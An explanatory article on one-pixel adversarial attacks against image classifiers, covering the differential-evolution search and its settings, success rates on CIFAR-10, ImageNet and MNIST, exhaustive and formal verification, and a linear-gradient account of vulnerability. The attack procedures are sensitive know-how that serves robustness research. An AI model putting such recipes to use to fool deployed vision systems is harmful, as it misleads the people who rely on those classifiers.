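# Why changing a single pixel can fool a deep image classifier: nonlinearity, decision boundaries and the limits of visualising them

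## What a one-pixel adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, or in only a few places, so that a classifier mislabels it although a person would not. In a one-pixel adversarial example, changing the colour of a single pixel in an image is enough to change the classifier's label. The standard reference, *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), mostly uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship.

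Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel in a 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a dog could make a trained network label it "cat". Different one-pixel changes produced "truck", "airplane" and the other six wrong classes. The network's confidence was close to 100% in all nine cases. Su and colleagues describe images that can be pushed into every wrong class as rare, but images that one pixel can push into at least one wrong class are much more common.

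### From pixels to a label

The network receives the photograph as a list of numbers. Each of its 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts each value between 0 and 1, so the photograph becomes one point $x$ in the 3,072-dimensional cube $[0,1]^{3072}$. Every other image of that size is a point in the same cube.

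A convolutional network turns this point into a label in stages. In the outline that Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, give of the standard design, convolution layers extract useful features from the image, pooling layers shrink the resulting maps, and fully connected layers at the end combine the features into one value per class. The raw scores, before any conversion into probabilities, are the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_{10}(x)$. The label is the class with the highest logit. The usual conversion into probabilities is

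$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

and the "confidence" in reports of these experiments is the probability of the winning class.

For the question of when a label flips, logits are more convenient than probabilities. Write $y$ for the true class. The margin, in the notation of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on attacks that change few pixels, is

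$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

the true class's logit minus the highest of the others. If "dog" scores 9 and the runner-up "cat" scores 5, the margin is 4. The label flips when the margin falls below zero.

A small change in probability can correspond to a large change in the margin. The online programming tutorial *One Pixel Attack* runs a search on a photograph of a deer that a network labels correctly with 99.96% confidence. The best single change the search finds, turning one pixel red, lowers the confidence to 95.03%, and the label stays "deer". The odds of "deer" against the nine other classes together fall from about 2,500 to 1 to about 19 to 1. This is a drop of nearly 5 on the logit scale, most of what was needed to change the label.

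The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. For a correctly classified image, the relevant part is the surface $m(x) = 0$, which separates inputs the network labels correctly from those it labels wrongly. An adversarial image is $x' = x + \delta$, where the change $\delta$ moves the image across this surface.

The last ingredient is the gradient, $g = \nabla m(x)$. It is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each number in the image, and each slope is the rate at which the margin rises when that number alone increases a little. If pixel $i$ changes by $v = (v_R, v_G, v_B)$, the gradient gives a first-order prediction of the effect:

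$$\Delta m \approx g_{i,R}\,v_R + g_{i,G}\,v_G + g_{i,B}\,v_B.$$

The prediction is exact if the network's output changes linearly all the way from $x$ to the changed image. A one-pixel change can be large, so how far real networks depart from linearity matters a good deal.

### Small by one measure, long by another

There are three common ways to measure the size of a change $\delta$, and they disagree sharply about a single pixel. The L0 size counts the pixels that differ. For colour images Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel once if any of its three channels has changed, so a complete recolouring has L0 size 1 even though it alters three of the 3,072 numbers. The L2 size is ordinary straight-line length, and the L-infinity size is the largest change in any one number:

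$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i,c} \delta_{ic}^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_{i,c} |\delta_{ic}|.$$

A one-pixel change is the smallest nonzero change as measured by L0. Measured by L-infinity, it can be as large as possible, since a channel can go from 0 to 1. Its L2 length is at most $\sqrt{1+1+1} = \sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, which it reaches when all three channels change by 1, as when a black pixel becomes white.

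Shifting every one of the 3,072 values by 1/32, or about 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, alters the whole picture faintly. In the space of images, the length of that change is $\tfrac{1}{32}\sqrt{3072} = \sqrt{3}$, the same as for the most extreme one-pixel change. The one-pixel change differs in that all of the distance lies in three coordinates.

The changes Su and colleagues found were not quite so extreme, but they were large. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, they averaged between 123 and 145 steps out of 255 per channel of the altered pixel, which implies an average L2 length of at least 0.8 to 1.0, depending on the network.

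The attack is often described as invisible. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) write in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* that it misleads a classifier without perceptible changes to the image. But Croce and Hein write that when an attack limits only the number of pixels, the altered pixels usually have a completely different colour from their surroundings, and people spot them easily. Su, Vargas and Sakurai, who invented the one-pixel attack, concede in a companion paper, *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution* (2019), that a one-pixel change can hardly be imperceptible, since the attack's whole strength is concentrated in one place. Given the size of the measured colour changes, that seems right for a 32 by 32 image, though one pixel among some 51,500 in a 227 by 227 image is much easier to overlook. The example is adversarial because the stray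 dot gives a person no reason to call the dog a truck, whether or not the person notices it.

### The set of permitted changes

The images that can be made by changing one pixel to any permitted colour form a precise region around the original image. When a given pixel's colour varies and all the others stay fixed, its red, green and blue values each run from 0 to 1, so the reachable images fill a three-dimensional cube. The original image is the point in that cube given by the pixel's present colour. Each of the 1,024 pixels has its own cube, and the original image is the only point the cubes share, because every other point in a pixel's cube changes that pixel, which stays fixed in all the other cubes.

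With whole-number colour values, each cube holds $256^3$, or about 16.8 million, images, and the 1,024 cubes together hold about 17.2 billion. That is far too many to test routinely, but it is a tiny fraction of the full space. The midpoint between two one-pixel changes at different pixels differs from the original image in two pixels, so it lies outside the set. A search therefore cannot move in a straight line from one cube to another without leaving the permitted region.

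Su and colleagues use a simpler picture, which Morshed and colleagues reproduce. They draw a three-pixel image as a point in three-dimensional space, with three perpendicular lines through it, one per pixel. The lines are correct if each pixel has one value, as in a greyscale image. For colour images they are a shorthand. In the companion paper's formulas, each coordinate explicitly stands for a pixel's three channel values together. An accurate drawing for three colour pixels would need nine dimensions and show three cubes that meet at a point.

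The search for a label flip depends on whether one colour channel of the pixel can change or all three. With one channel, the possible values lie on a line, those that flip the label form one or more intervals, and the search only has to go up or down. With three, the possible colours fill a cube, and those that flip the label form solid regions, which can have curved sides and can be impossible to reach by varying one channel at a time. Croce and Hein test only the cube's eight corners, where each channel is either fully on or fully off. For 1,024 pixels, this takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 images, few enough to check them all, but it would miss a flip that occurs only at an intermediate colour.

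### Searching with differential evolution

Su and colleagues searched the cubes with differential evolution, a general optimisation method that Storn and Price (1997) designed in *Differential Evolution* for functions that may have no usable derivative. The method keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines old candidates to make new ones, and replaces an old candidate only if the new one does better.

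Here each candidate consists of five numbers: the column and row of a pixel, and the red, green and blue values of its new colour. The altered pixel in the deer photograph, for example, is the candidate (28, 22, 216, 0, 0). Su and colleagues started with 400 candidates, with positions drawn evenly over the image and colour values drawn from a bell curve centred on 128. In each round they produced 400 new candidates by the rule

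$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{r1} + F\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3}), \qquad F = 0.5,$$

where $x_{r1}$, $x_{r2}$ and $x_{r3}$ are three different candidates picked at random. Suppose the three are (10, 20, 200, 30, 40), (14, 8, 120, 90, 60) and (12, 12, 160, 50, 60). Half the difference between the last two is (1, −2, −20, 20, 0), and adding it to the first gives (11, 18, 180, 50, 40): a pixel close to the first candidate's, in a somewhat different colour. Each new candidate then competes with the old one that has the same index in the population, and the better of the two survives.

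In one version of their paper, Su and colleagues put a plus sign inside the bracket, where Storn and Price's formula has a minus. This is almost certainly a misprint. A later version has the minus sign, and the companion paper explains that the method uses a difference to get a step of meaningful size. A sum would also work badly. With $F = 0.5$, the average new candidate would have twice the average coordinates of the old ones, which would put a typical pixel off the edge of the image and a typical colour value above 255. Differences average out to zero, and they shrink as the candidates gather around a promising pixel, so the search becomes finer.

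The search ran for at most 100 rounds, stopping sooner if the probabilities had moved far enough. This allowed about 40,000 trials, but the averages for the three CIFAR-10 networks were between 12,400 and 20,000. The search used only the class probabilities that the network returned for each trial image. In this literature, such a search is called "black-box" because it needs no gradients, weights or knowledge of the architecture.

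Even 40,000 trials cover only about one in 430,000 of the permitted images, so a failed search does not show that no one-pixel adversarial example exists. Su and colleagues expected more rounds or a larger population to find more. Anyone can check an example that the search does find.

### Targeted and untargeted changes

What counts as success depends on the goal. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class $t$, chosen in advance, and the search looks for

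$$\max_{\delta}\; p_t(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_0 \leq 1,$$

with the colours kept within their range. It succeeds only if $t$ ends up as the label. Some searches aimed at one class landed in another, and Su and colleagues did not count these as targeted successes. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, which is the same as asking for a negative margin. It is the easier task, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one.

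In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted searches per image, one for each wrong class, and counted the image as vulnerable to an untargeted attack if at least one search succeeded. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they searched directly for a change that lowered the probability of the true class. With so many classes, the true class can fall below 5% and still be the most probable, so they had to compare it with the most probable wrong class at the end to tell whether the classification had changed.

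### The puzzle

One pixel is 0.098% of a CIFAR-10 image. After the change, the other 1,023 pixels still show the same dog. For the label to flip, the change to that one pixel must more than cancel the lead that "dog" had over some other class in the original image. Su and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 images, and their success rate ranged from under a quarter to nearly three quarters, depending on the network and the set of photographs. More than a year after the first paper, Vargas and Su still called the attack "puzzling and largely unexplained" in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (2019).

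## How often changing one pixel is enough

Su and colleagues reported success rates from under a quarter to nearly three quarters, using two sets of photographs. They attacked three standard convolutional networks: an all-convolutional network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. For each network they drew 500 photographs at random, first from the Kaggle competition site's version of the CIFAR-10 test set and later from the original test set. The table gives the share of images that changing one pixel moved into any wrong class. The middle column gives the results of a cruder search that tried pixels and colours at random.

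| Network | Kaggle images, differential evolution | Kaggle images, random changes | Original test set, differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| NiN | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

With 500 images, sampling error is around four percentage points either way. The order of NiN and VGG16 on the original test set could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gap between the two test sets is far too large for chance to explain.

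### Why the two test sets disagree

The Kaggle set holds 300,000 images, and many are not clean photographs. Su and colleagues noticed duplicates, rotated, clipped and blurred pictures, and some with a few random bad pixels. Kaggle has not released the procedure that produced them. The networks were more accurate and more confident on the original photographs, so the attack probably had a larger margin to overcome there.

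The two experiments also selected images differently. On the original test set, Su and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified correctly. On the Kaggle set, they included misclassified ones too, and appear to have used the network's prediction as the starting label. If so, a change that corrected a misclassification could count as a success.

Images that were already misclassified can explain only a small part of the gap, though. AllConv had an accuracy of 86.9%. If that held for the 500 Kaggle images and all of the remaining 13.1% counted as successes, one pixel would still have flipped 55.6 of every 86.9 correctly classified images, or 64%, nearly three times the rate on the original test set. This bound is rough because accuracy on the damaged images may have been lower, but most of the gap must have another cause.

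Some of the difference may come from changes to the experiment. Before the second round, Su and colleagues removed a pooling layer from NiN and a normalisation step from AllConv. They also cut the search from 400 candidates and 100 rounds to 300 candidates and 50 rounds, at least for the targeted attacks, because successful searches on the Kaggle images had always finished early. A shorter search can only lower the measured rate. So the original test set is the better guide to ordinary photographs, but its figures of roughly a quarter to a third may be somewhat low.

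Changing one pixel can move most vulnerable images into only one or two wrong classes. On the original test set, targeted searches succeeded in 3.6% to 6.0% of attempts. With nine attempts per image, that is an average of 1.4 to 1.8 reachable classes per vulnerable image. On the Kaggle images, the same calculation gives 2.4 to 2.9.

Several other figures for these experiments have been published, none of them for the original test set. The 68.36% in the paper's abstract is the average of the three Kaggle rates. A later version of the paper lowers NiN's Kaggle rate to 71.66%. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives a success rate of 70.97% and an average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong label, whereas the version of the paper with the rates in the table reports average confidences between 65% and 79%.

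### How common the vulnerable pixels are

Random one-pixel changes altered the predicted label for about half of the Kaggle images on AllConv. Su and colleagues concluded that pixels able to change the label are quite common. Estimating how common requires knowing how many random changes they tried per image, and their paper is inconsistent about this. It describes 100 tries per image, but also gives a budget of 80,000 evaluations for both random search and differential evolution, which is twice what their differential evolution settings allow.

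The two budgets give very different estimates of how many one-pixel changes work. For an even chance of success within 100 tries, about 0.7% of an image's permitted one-pixel changes must flip the label, which is more than 100 million of the 17.2 billion. With 80,000 tries, one change in 115,000 is enough, or about 150,000 in all. The paper's description of how confidence was measured also refers to 100 tries, so the first estimate seems more likely. On either estimate, a typical vulnerable image has many one-pixel changes that work, and the attack does not depend on finding one exact colour.

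On VGG16, by contrast, differential evolution succeeded on four times as many images as random search did. The changes that flip this network's label must therefore usually be rarer, though they exist for nearly as many images.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted vulnerable pixels more directly in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*. They modified differential evolution to find many of these pixels in one run. They divided each candidate's score by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood was, so that candidates spread out over the image instead of gathering around one pixel. At the end, they tested each surviving candidate alone and kept those that flipped the label. They used only photographs that the network classified correctly, 1,000 from CIFAR-10 and 500 from ImageNet.

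| Images and network | Accuracy | Images that one pixel can flip | Vulnerable pixels found per such image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.0% | 28.4% | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 91.5% | 32.6% | 40.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 86.0% | 60.2% | 41.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 11.7% | 28.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 75.9% | 10.7% | 21.6 |

On CIFAR-10, changing any one of at least 4% or so of the pixels in a vulnerable image could flip its label. Ten runs of the original attack found only 1.3 to 2.7 such pixels per image. The 4% figure is a minimum because the search's final population had only 200 candidates.

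The NiN rate is close to the 35.2% that Su and colleagues measured on the same test set. The VGG16 rate is almost twice theirs, although the two VGG16 networks have nearly the same accuracy. A more thorough search may explain some of the difference, but it did not raise the rate for NiN. Two networks of the same design seem able to differ considerably in vulnerability, depending on implementation and training details. High accuracy also gives little protection. ResNet18 classifies 94% of the test photographs correctly, but changing one pixel can still flip more than a quarter of those.

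### Larger images

Su and colleagues also tested AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on 150 ImageNet photographs resized to 227 by 227 pixels. Altering one pixel changed the label of 16.04% of them, or about 24 images. A standard 95% confidence interval for 24 out of 150 runs from 11% to 23%.

Morshed and colleagues attribute the drop from CIFAR-10 to the larger input and to richer features. But the search was also much sparser. The ImageNet images have 50 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, but Su and colleagues, short of time, kept the same maximum number of trials. Their 400 starting candidates amount to one for every 2.6 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image and one for every 129 pixels of an ImageNet image. Even the maximum of 40,000 trials is less than one per ImageNet pixel. The search must have missed some vulnerable images, and there is no way to tell from this experiment how many.

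Zhao and colleagues' results still suggest that the drop is real. For ImageNet, they resized the photographs to 224 by 224 and used four times as many candidates as for CIFAR-10. Changing one pixel flipped the classification of 11.7% of the images on AlexNet and 10.7% on ResNet50, well under half the lowest CIFAR-10 rate. Four independent runs of the original attack, combined, gave nearly the same figures, 10.4% and 10.6%. If the searches were missing most of the vulnerable images, the two methods would probably disagree more, though both rely on differential evolution and could miss the same ones.

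The vulnerable pixels are also much sparser. Zhao and colleagues found 20 to 30 per vulnerable image, about 0.05% of its pixels. Changing the label to a chosen class almost never worked. Thousands of targeted attempts on ImageNet succeeded four times on AlexNet and fourteen times on ResNet50.

These results don't isolate the effect of image size, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, and the networks and training photographs also differ. A cleaner test would be to train one network design on the same photographs at several resolutions, then attack each trained network with the same number of trials per pixel.

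### Testing every change

All the rates so far are lower bounds, because the searches covered only a sample of the permitted changes. An exhaustive search gives the exact rate because it tests every permitted change.

Testing every possible one-pixel change is practical for small greyscale images. *AESOP* (2023) describes such a search on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each pixel has a single value from 0 to 255, which gives 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 images to test per digit, and a graphics processor can test many of them at once. The search covered all 10,000 test digits on three convolutional networks. One network misclassified only 0.22% of the unaltered digits, but changing one pixel could change its classification of 2.16% of them. Across the three networks, the share of digits vulnerable to a one-pixel change was three to ten times the ordinary error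 rate.

The 2.16% is a full count, so for the remaining 97.84% of the digits, no whole-number grey value at any single pixel changes this network's label. An explanation of one-pixel changes has to account for both the digits whose label can be changed and those whose label can't.

The exhaustive results also help explain why sampled searches do as well as they do. Vulnerable pixels tend to be next to each other, and at each one a long run of grey values usually fools the classifier. Testing only one pixel in every block of four would still catch 94.5% of the cases the full search found, and testing only one grey value in five would catch 99%.

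Trying every one-pixel change is impractical for routine use on colour images. One CIFAR-10 photograph has 17.2 billion permitted one-pixel changes, more than eight times as many as all 10,000 MNIST digits combined. Croce and Hein's eight-colour test is feasible, but it can't rule out a successful change to one of the other colours.

Another approach is to order the trials better. In *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023), Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen start from a search program with blanks in it. For a given classifier, their system OPPSLA looks for conditions on the image's pixels and the classifier's output that fill the blanks and let the program succeed in few trials. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the resulting programs often needed about a tenth as many trials as earlier attacks, with a success rate that Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen describe as state of the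 art. A program made for one classifier also worked on others, which suggests that similar pixels are worth trying first in different networks. However, a failed search does not rule out a successful attack with a colour it did not try.

### Proving that no change works

Formal verification can close that gap because it covers a whole range of colours in one calculation. For a one-pixel change, a verifier holds all the other pixels fixed, lets the chosen pixel's values range from 0 to 1, and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is above zero, no colour at that pixel can flip the label, including the colours between the whole-number steps. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1,024 such proofs, one per pixel, would show that no one-pixel change can flip the label.

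Published work on this kind of proof has concentrated on changes to several pixels, where the number of cases grows rapidly. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and there are about 16 billion ways to choose four of them and 2.4 trillion ways to choose five. *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) presents Calzone, a verifier that avoids checking these sets one at a time. If no change to a block of, say, 50 pixels alters the network's label, then no change to any four pixels in that block alters it either. Calzone therefore only needs to verify a collection of blocks such that every set of four pixels lies inside at least one of them.

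For example, an image with seven pixels, A to G, has 21 pairs of pixels that could be changed. The seven blocks ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE and CFG contain every pair, so seven proofs, one per block, can replace 21.

The block verifier is fast but approximate. It replaces the network's nonlinear steps with straight-line bounds, which can be too loose to prove a true statement. When a proof fails, Calzone splits the block into smaller ones and tries again. If the proof still fails for a block with only as many pixels as the attack may change, it can use a slower, exact method. Calzone then either proves that the network is robust on that image or establishes that it isn't.

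Calzone often could not finish within five hours for five-pixel changes. In *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of blocks by letting them differ in size. On robust images, their verifier, CoVerD, was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four-pixel changes and 5.1 times as fast for five-pixel changes. It also proved some images robust to any six-pixel change, within 42 minutes. The tests used convolutional and fully connected networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

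Some images have been proved safe from every four-pixel change, so changing a single pixel to any colour cannot flip their labels either. But an image that fails the four-pixel test may still be safe from every one-pixel change.

Comparisons between attacks also need to account for how many pixels each one changes, since extra pixels raise the success rate quickly. On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues raised their success rate against AllConv from 68.7% to 86.5% by changing three pixels instead of one.

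### Where measurements are missing

Papers on one-pixel attacks sometimes group together success rates from different kinds of test. In their systematic review, Morshed and colleagues list an 83% success rate on CIFAR-10 for a method called CriPI among one-pixel results, although it is a five-pixel result. They also list a 91% rate for making a medical classifier miss dividing cells in tissue images, which has little in common with sorting photographs into ten classes. They warn against ranking methods by such numbers because the studies differ in their images, networks, goals and search settings.

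Their review covers 32 studies published between 2017 and early 2026. Most rely on small collections such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the reviewers rated only four as having highly diverse data. They judged 28 of the 32 to be reproducible, but found full code for only two.

The largest gap in the evidence is on newer kinds of network. Nearly all the measurements are on convolutional networks, and even ResNet, the most recent design in the tables above, dates from 2015. Morshed and colleagues found almost no standardised one-pixel measurements on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. They found the same lack of measurements for the image-processing parts of models that handle both images and text, such as CLIP. They caution that this lack of measurements is not evidence that the newer networks are either more or less vulnerable.

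## What one pixel can do if the network behaves linearly

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas earlier accounts had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. This is the best-known explanation of adversarial examples, and it deals with changes to every pixel at once, whose effects add up. A linear function can also respond strongly to a single input, so the explanation could cover one-pixel changes too. Some arithmetic shows when one pixel would be enough.

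### Many tiny changes that add up

A linear score multiplies each input value $x_k$ by a weight $w_k$ and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker may change every value by at most $\varepsilon$. The score rises most if each value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The total change is then

$$\varepsilon \sum_{k=1}^{n} |w_k| = \varepsilon\, n\, \bar w,$$

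where $n$ is the number of values and $\bar w$ the average absolute weight. The limit $\varepsilon$ stays the same however large the image is, but the sum grows with $n$. In an image with thousands of values, changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues call this a kind of "accidental steganography", because the score picks up a faint pattern that matches its weights even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

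For a network, the gradient replaces the weights, and the first-order prediction for the largest drop in the margin is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this prediction to work because ReLU units and several other common components are designed to behave almost linearly, which makes networks easier to train. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it raised a linear classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 images, whose pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing.

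### The same sum with three terms

Changing one pixel leaves only three terms in the sum, one per colour channel, but each channel can move much further. If the margin's slope for a channel is positive, the most harmful move takes that channel down to 0. If the slope is negative, the most harmful move takes it up to 1. With $r_{ic}$ for the room that channel $c$ of pixel $i$ has in the harmful direction, the largest predicted drop in the margin is

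$$\sum_{c} |g_{ic}|\, r_{ic}.$$

In a linear network, the label flips if this exceeds the margin $m(x)$ for at least one pixel.

If all 3,072 slopes of a CIFAR-10 image were equally steep, one pixel could do very little. Moving its three values across their whole range would have the same effect as shifting every value in the image by 1/1,024 of that range, or a quarter of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The average changes that Su and colleagues found, 123 to 145 steps per channel, would equal shifting the whole image by 0.12 to 0.14 steps. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, found that changing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's classification takes an average shift of about 0.006 of the range, or 1.5 steps, which is more than ten times as large.

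Su and colleagues concluded from their success with single pixels that the build-up of small changes over many dimensions "might not be necessary" to explain why natural images are so sensitive. This follows from the experiment, since a one-pixel example has no build-up over thousands of inputs. Changing many pixels still helps a great deal, however. In their comparison, the fast gradient sign method fooled the NiN network on 93.7% of images by changing all 1,024 pixels, while changing one pixel fooled it on 35.2%.

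Changing one pixel can also fool a linear classifier if that pixel's weights are large enough relative to the margin, so the result doesn't show that the network is nonlinear. Suppose a linear score has a margin of 4, and a mid-grey pixel has slopes of 3, −4 and 2 in its three colour channels. Each channel can move by 0.5 in either direction, so changing the pixel can lower the margin by up to (3 + 4 + 2) × 0.5 = 4.5, which is enough to flip the label.

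Linearity alone does not make a classifier vulnerable. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) trained a linear classifier on artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The classifier learned weights near zero for the left half and nearly equal weights for the right. About 2,500 of the 5,000 pixels on the right of a black image would have to turn white for the image to reach the decision boundary, so changing one pixel moves it about 1/2,500 of the way. Whether one pixel can change a linear classifier's decision therefore depends on how much of the gradient falls on that pixel and how small the margin is.

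### How close the boundary would have to be

Both quantities fit into one comparison of distances. If the network is linear, the straight-line distance from the image to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the length of the gradient, a special case of a formula that Croce and Hein use in their attack. A one-pixel change of length $\ell$, in the most harmful colour direction, lowers the margin by $\ell\,\|g_i\|_2$, where $g_i$ holds the pixel's three slopes. The label therefore flips when

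$$\frac{m(x)}{\|g\|_2} \;<\; \ell \cdot \frac{\|g_i\|_2}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The left side is the distance to the boundary, and the right side is the step's length times the pixel's share of the gradient's length.

Su and colleagues' average changes of 123 to 145 levels per channel make $\ell$ roughly 0.84 to 0.98. Much longer steps are rarely available. If the harmful direction is up as often as down, a channel can move 127.5 levels in that direction on average, whatever its starting value, and the reported changes are close to that.

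A pixel's share of the gradient's length depends on how the slopes are distributed. A simple assumption is that all 3,072 slopes are independent draws from the same bell curve. The whole gradient is about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as long as the standard deviation of one slope. A typical pixel's three slopes have a combined length of about 1.7 standard deviations, while the strongest of the 1,024 pixels reaches about 4.1. The strongest pixel's slopes are therefore about 7% as long as the whole gradient, so changing that pixel can flip the label only if the boundary is within about 0.06 to 0.07 of the image.

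| How the slopes are spread | Strongest pixel's share of the gradient's length | Distance one pixel can cover |
|---|---|---|
| All equally steep | 3% | 0.03 |
| Independent draws from one bell curve | 7% | 0.06–0.07 |
| One exceptionally strong pixel | 20% | 0.17–0.20 |

Measured distances are of a similar size. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports the smallest changes that several attacks found for the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images on a normally trained Wide ResNet. The median L2 length was between 0.09 and 0.12, depending on the attack. Croce and Hein's average for their normally trained CIFAR-10 network was 0.21. The true distances may be somewhat smaller, because attacks can miss the smallest change. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 attack implementations and found none that always produced the smallest known change.

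Under the bell-curve assumption, one pixel could not flip a typical image on either network, but it could flip the images closest to the boundary. The number of such images depends on how the distances to the boundary are spread. If they were spread evenly between zero and twice the typical value, one pixel could flip a third or more of the images on the Wide ResNet and about one in seven on Croce and Hein's network. Su and colleagues' success rates on the original test set were between 23% and 35%. They tested different networks and the even spread is only a guess, so the agreement is only weak evidence, but it does mean that the linear account can't be dismissed on grounds of size alone.

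The same calculation gives a much lower rate for handwritten digits. An MNIST image has 784 values, one per pixel, and on the bell-curve assumption the largest component of the gradient would have about 12% of the gradient's length. Since a grey value can change by at most 1, changing one pixel could move the image at most about 0.12 towards the decision boundary. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* puts the median distance to the boundary at about 1.3, more than ten times as far. One pixel could therefore change the label only of digits unusually close to the boundary. The exhaustive search on MNIST found that one pixel could change the label of 2.16% of the digits on one network, which is consistent with this calculation, though again the networks differ.

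### How uneven real gradients are

The least reliable part of this estimate is the strongest pixel's share. A real gradient might have a few slopes so steep that a bell curve would almost never produce them, and they would change the estimate by a factor of several.

The published distances can be used to estimate the steepest value's share of the gradient's length. The L1 size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. In a linear network, the smallest L1 change that reaches the decision boundary alters only the steepest value, by the margin divided by that value's slope. Dividing the L2 distance by the L1 distance therefore gives the share. For the Wide ResNet, the better attacks found a median L1 distance of about 1.0, and the median L2 distance is 0.09, so the share is about 9%, compared with the bell curve's prediction of just under 7%. For Croce and Hein's network,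 the average L2 and L1 distances are 0.21 and 2.87, so the share is about 7%.

These figures probably understate the unevenness. Each value can change by at most 1, so a change with an L1 size of 2.87 must involve at least three values, and the attack must therefore use some less steep slopes. The calculation also divides one median or average by another and assumes linearity. Still, it does not suggest that a single value dominates the typical gradient.

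If the steepest value has 9% of the gradient's length, how far its pixel can move the image toward the decision boundary depends on the other two channels. With average room to change, the pixel could move the image 0.04 or 0.05 if the other channels had no slope, and about 0.15 if they were equally steep. The Wide ResNet's median distance to the boundary, 0.09, is between these figures, so a linear network with these properties could be vulnerable on a small minority of its images or on well over half of them.

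One-pixel changes are not small by L1 size. Su and colleagues' average change adds up to between 1.4 and 1.7 over the three channels, more than the 1.0 that is enough to fool the Wide ResNet on half of the images. If a one-pixel attack fails on those images, it is because all of the change has to go into one pixel, which may not have steep slopes or enough room for the change.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) offer more direct evidence about the gradients of CIFAR-10 networks. They trained networks in several ways and compared the sum of the absolute slopes of the training loss with the straight-line length of its gradient. The two were almost exactly proportional across the networks, as expected if the slopes behaved like uncorrelated variables with equal variance. This supports the bell-curve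 assumption for most of the slopes, but it can't rule out one exceptional pixel. A pixel with 20% of the gradient's length has only 4% of its squared length, so removing it would shorten the gradient by 2%, which would be hard to see in a plot of averages. Settling the question would require the strongest pixel's share of the gradient for each image, along with the results of a one-pixel attack on the same network.

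All of this also assumes that the slopes stay the same while the pixel moves across half its range. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on this assumption, finding that even the fast gradient sign method, which changes each value only slightly, usually moves an image into a different linear region of the network.

### What happens in larger images

The linear account predicts that as images get larger, changing every pixel slightly has more effect and changing a single pixel has less. Before training, engineers usually give a unit with $d$ inputs random weights whose variance is proportional to $1/d$, so that signals keep their strength from layer to layer. A typical weight is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. If every input changes by $\varepsilon$, the effects add up to a total proportional to $\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot 1/\sqrt{d} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$.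 Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth proportional to $d$, but they had not allowed for the smaller weights. A one-pixel change alters only three inputs, one per colour channel, so its effect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

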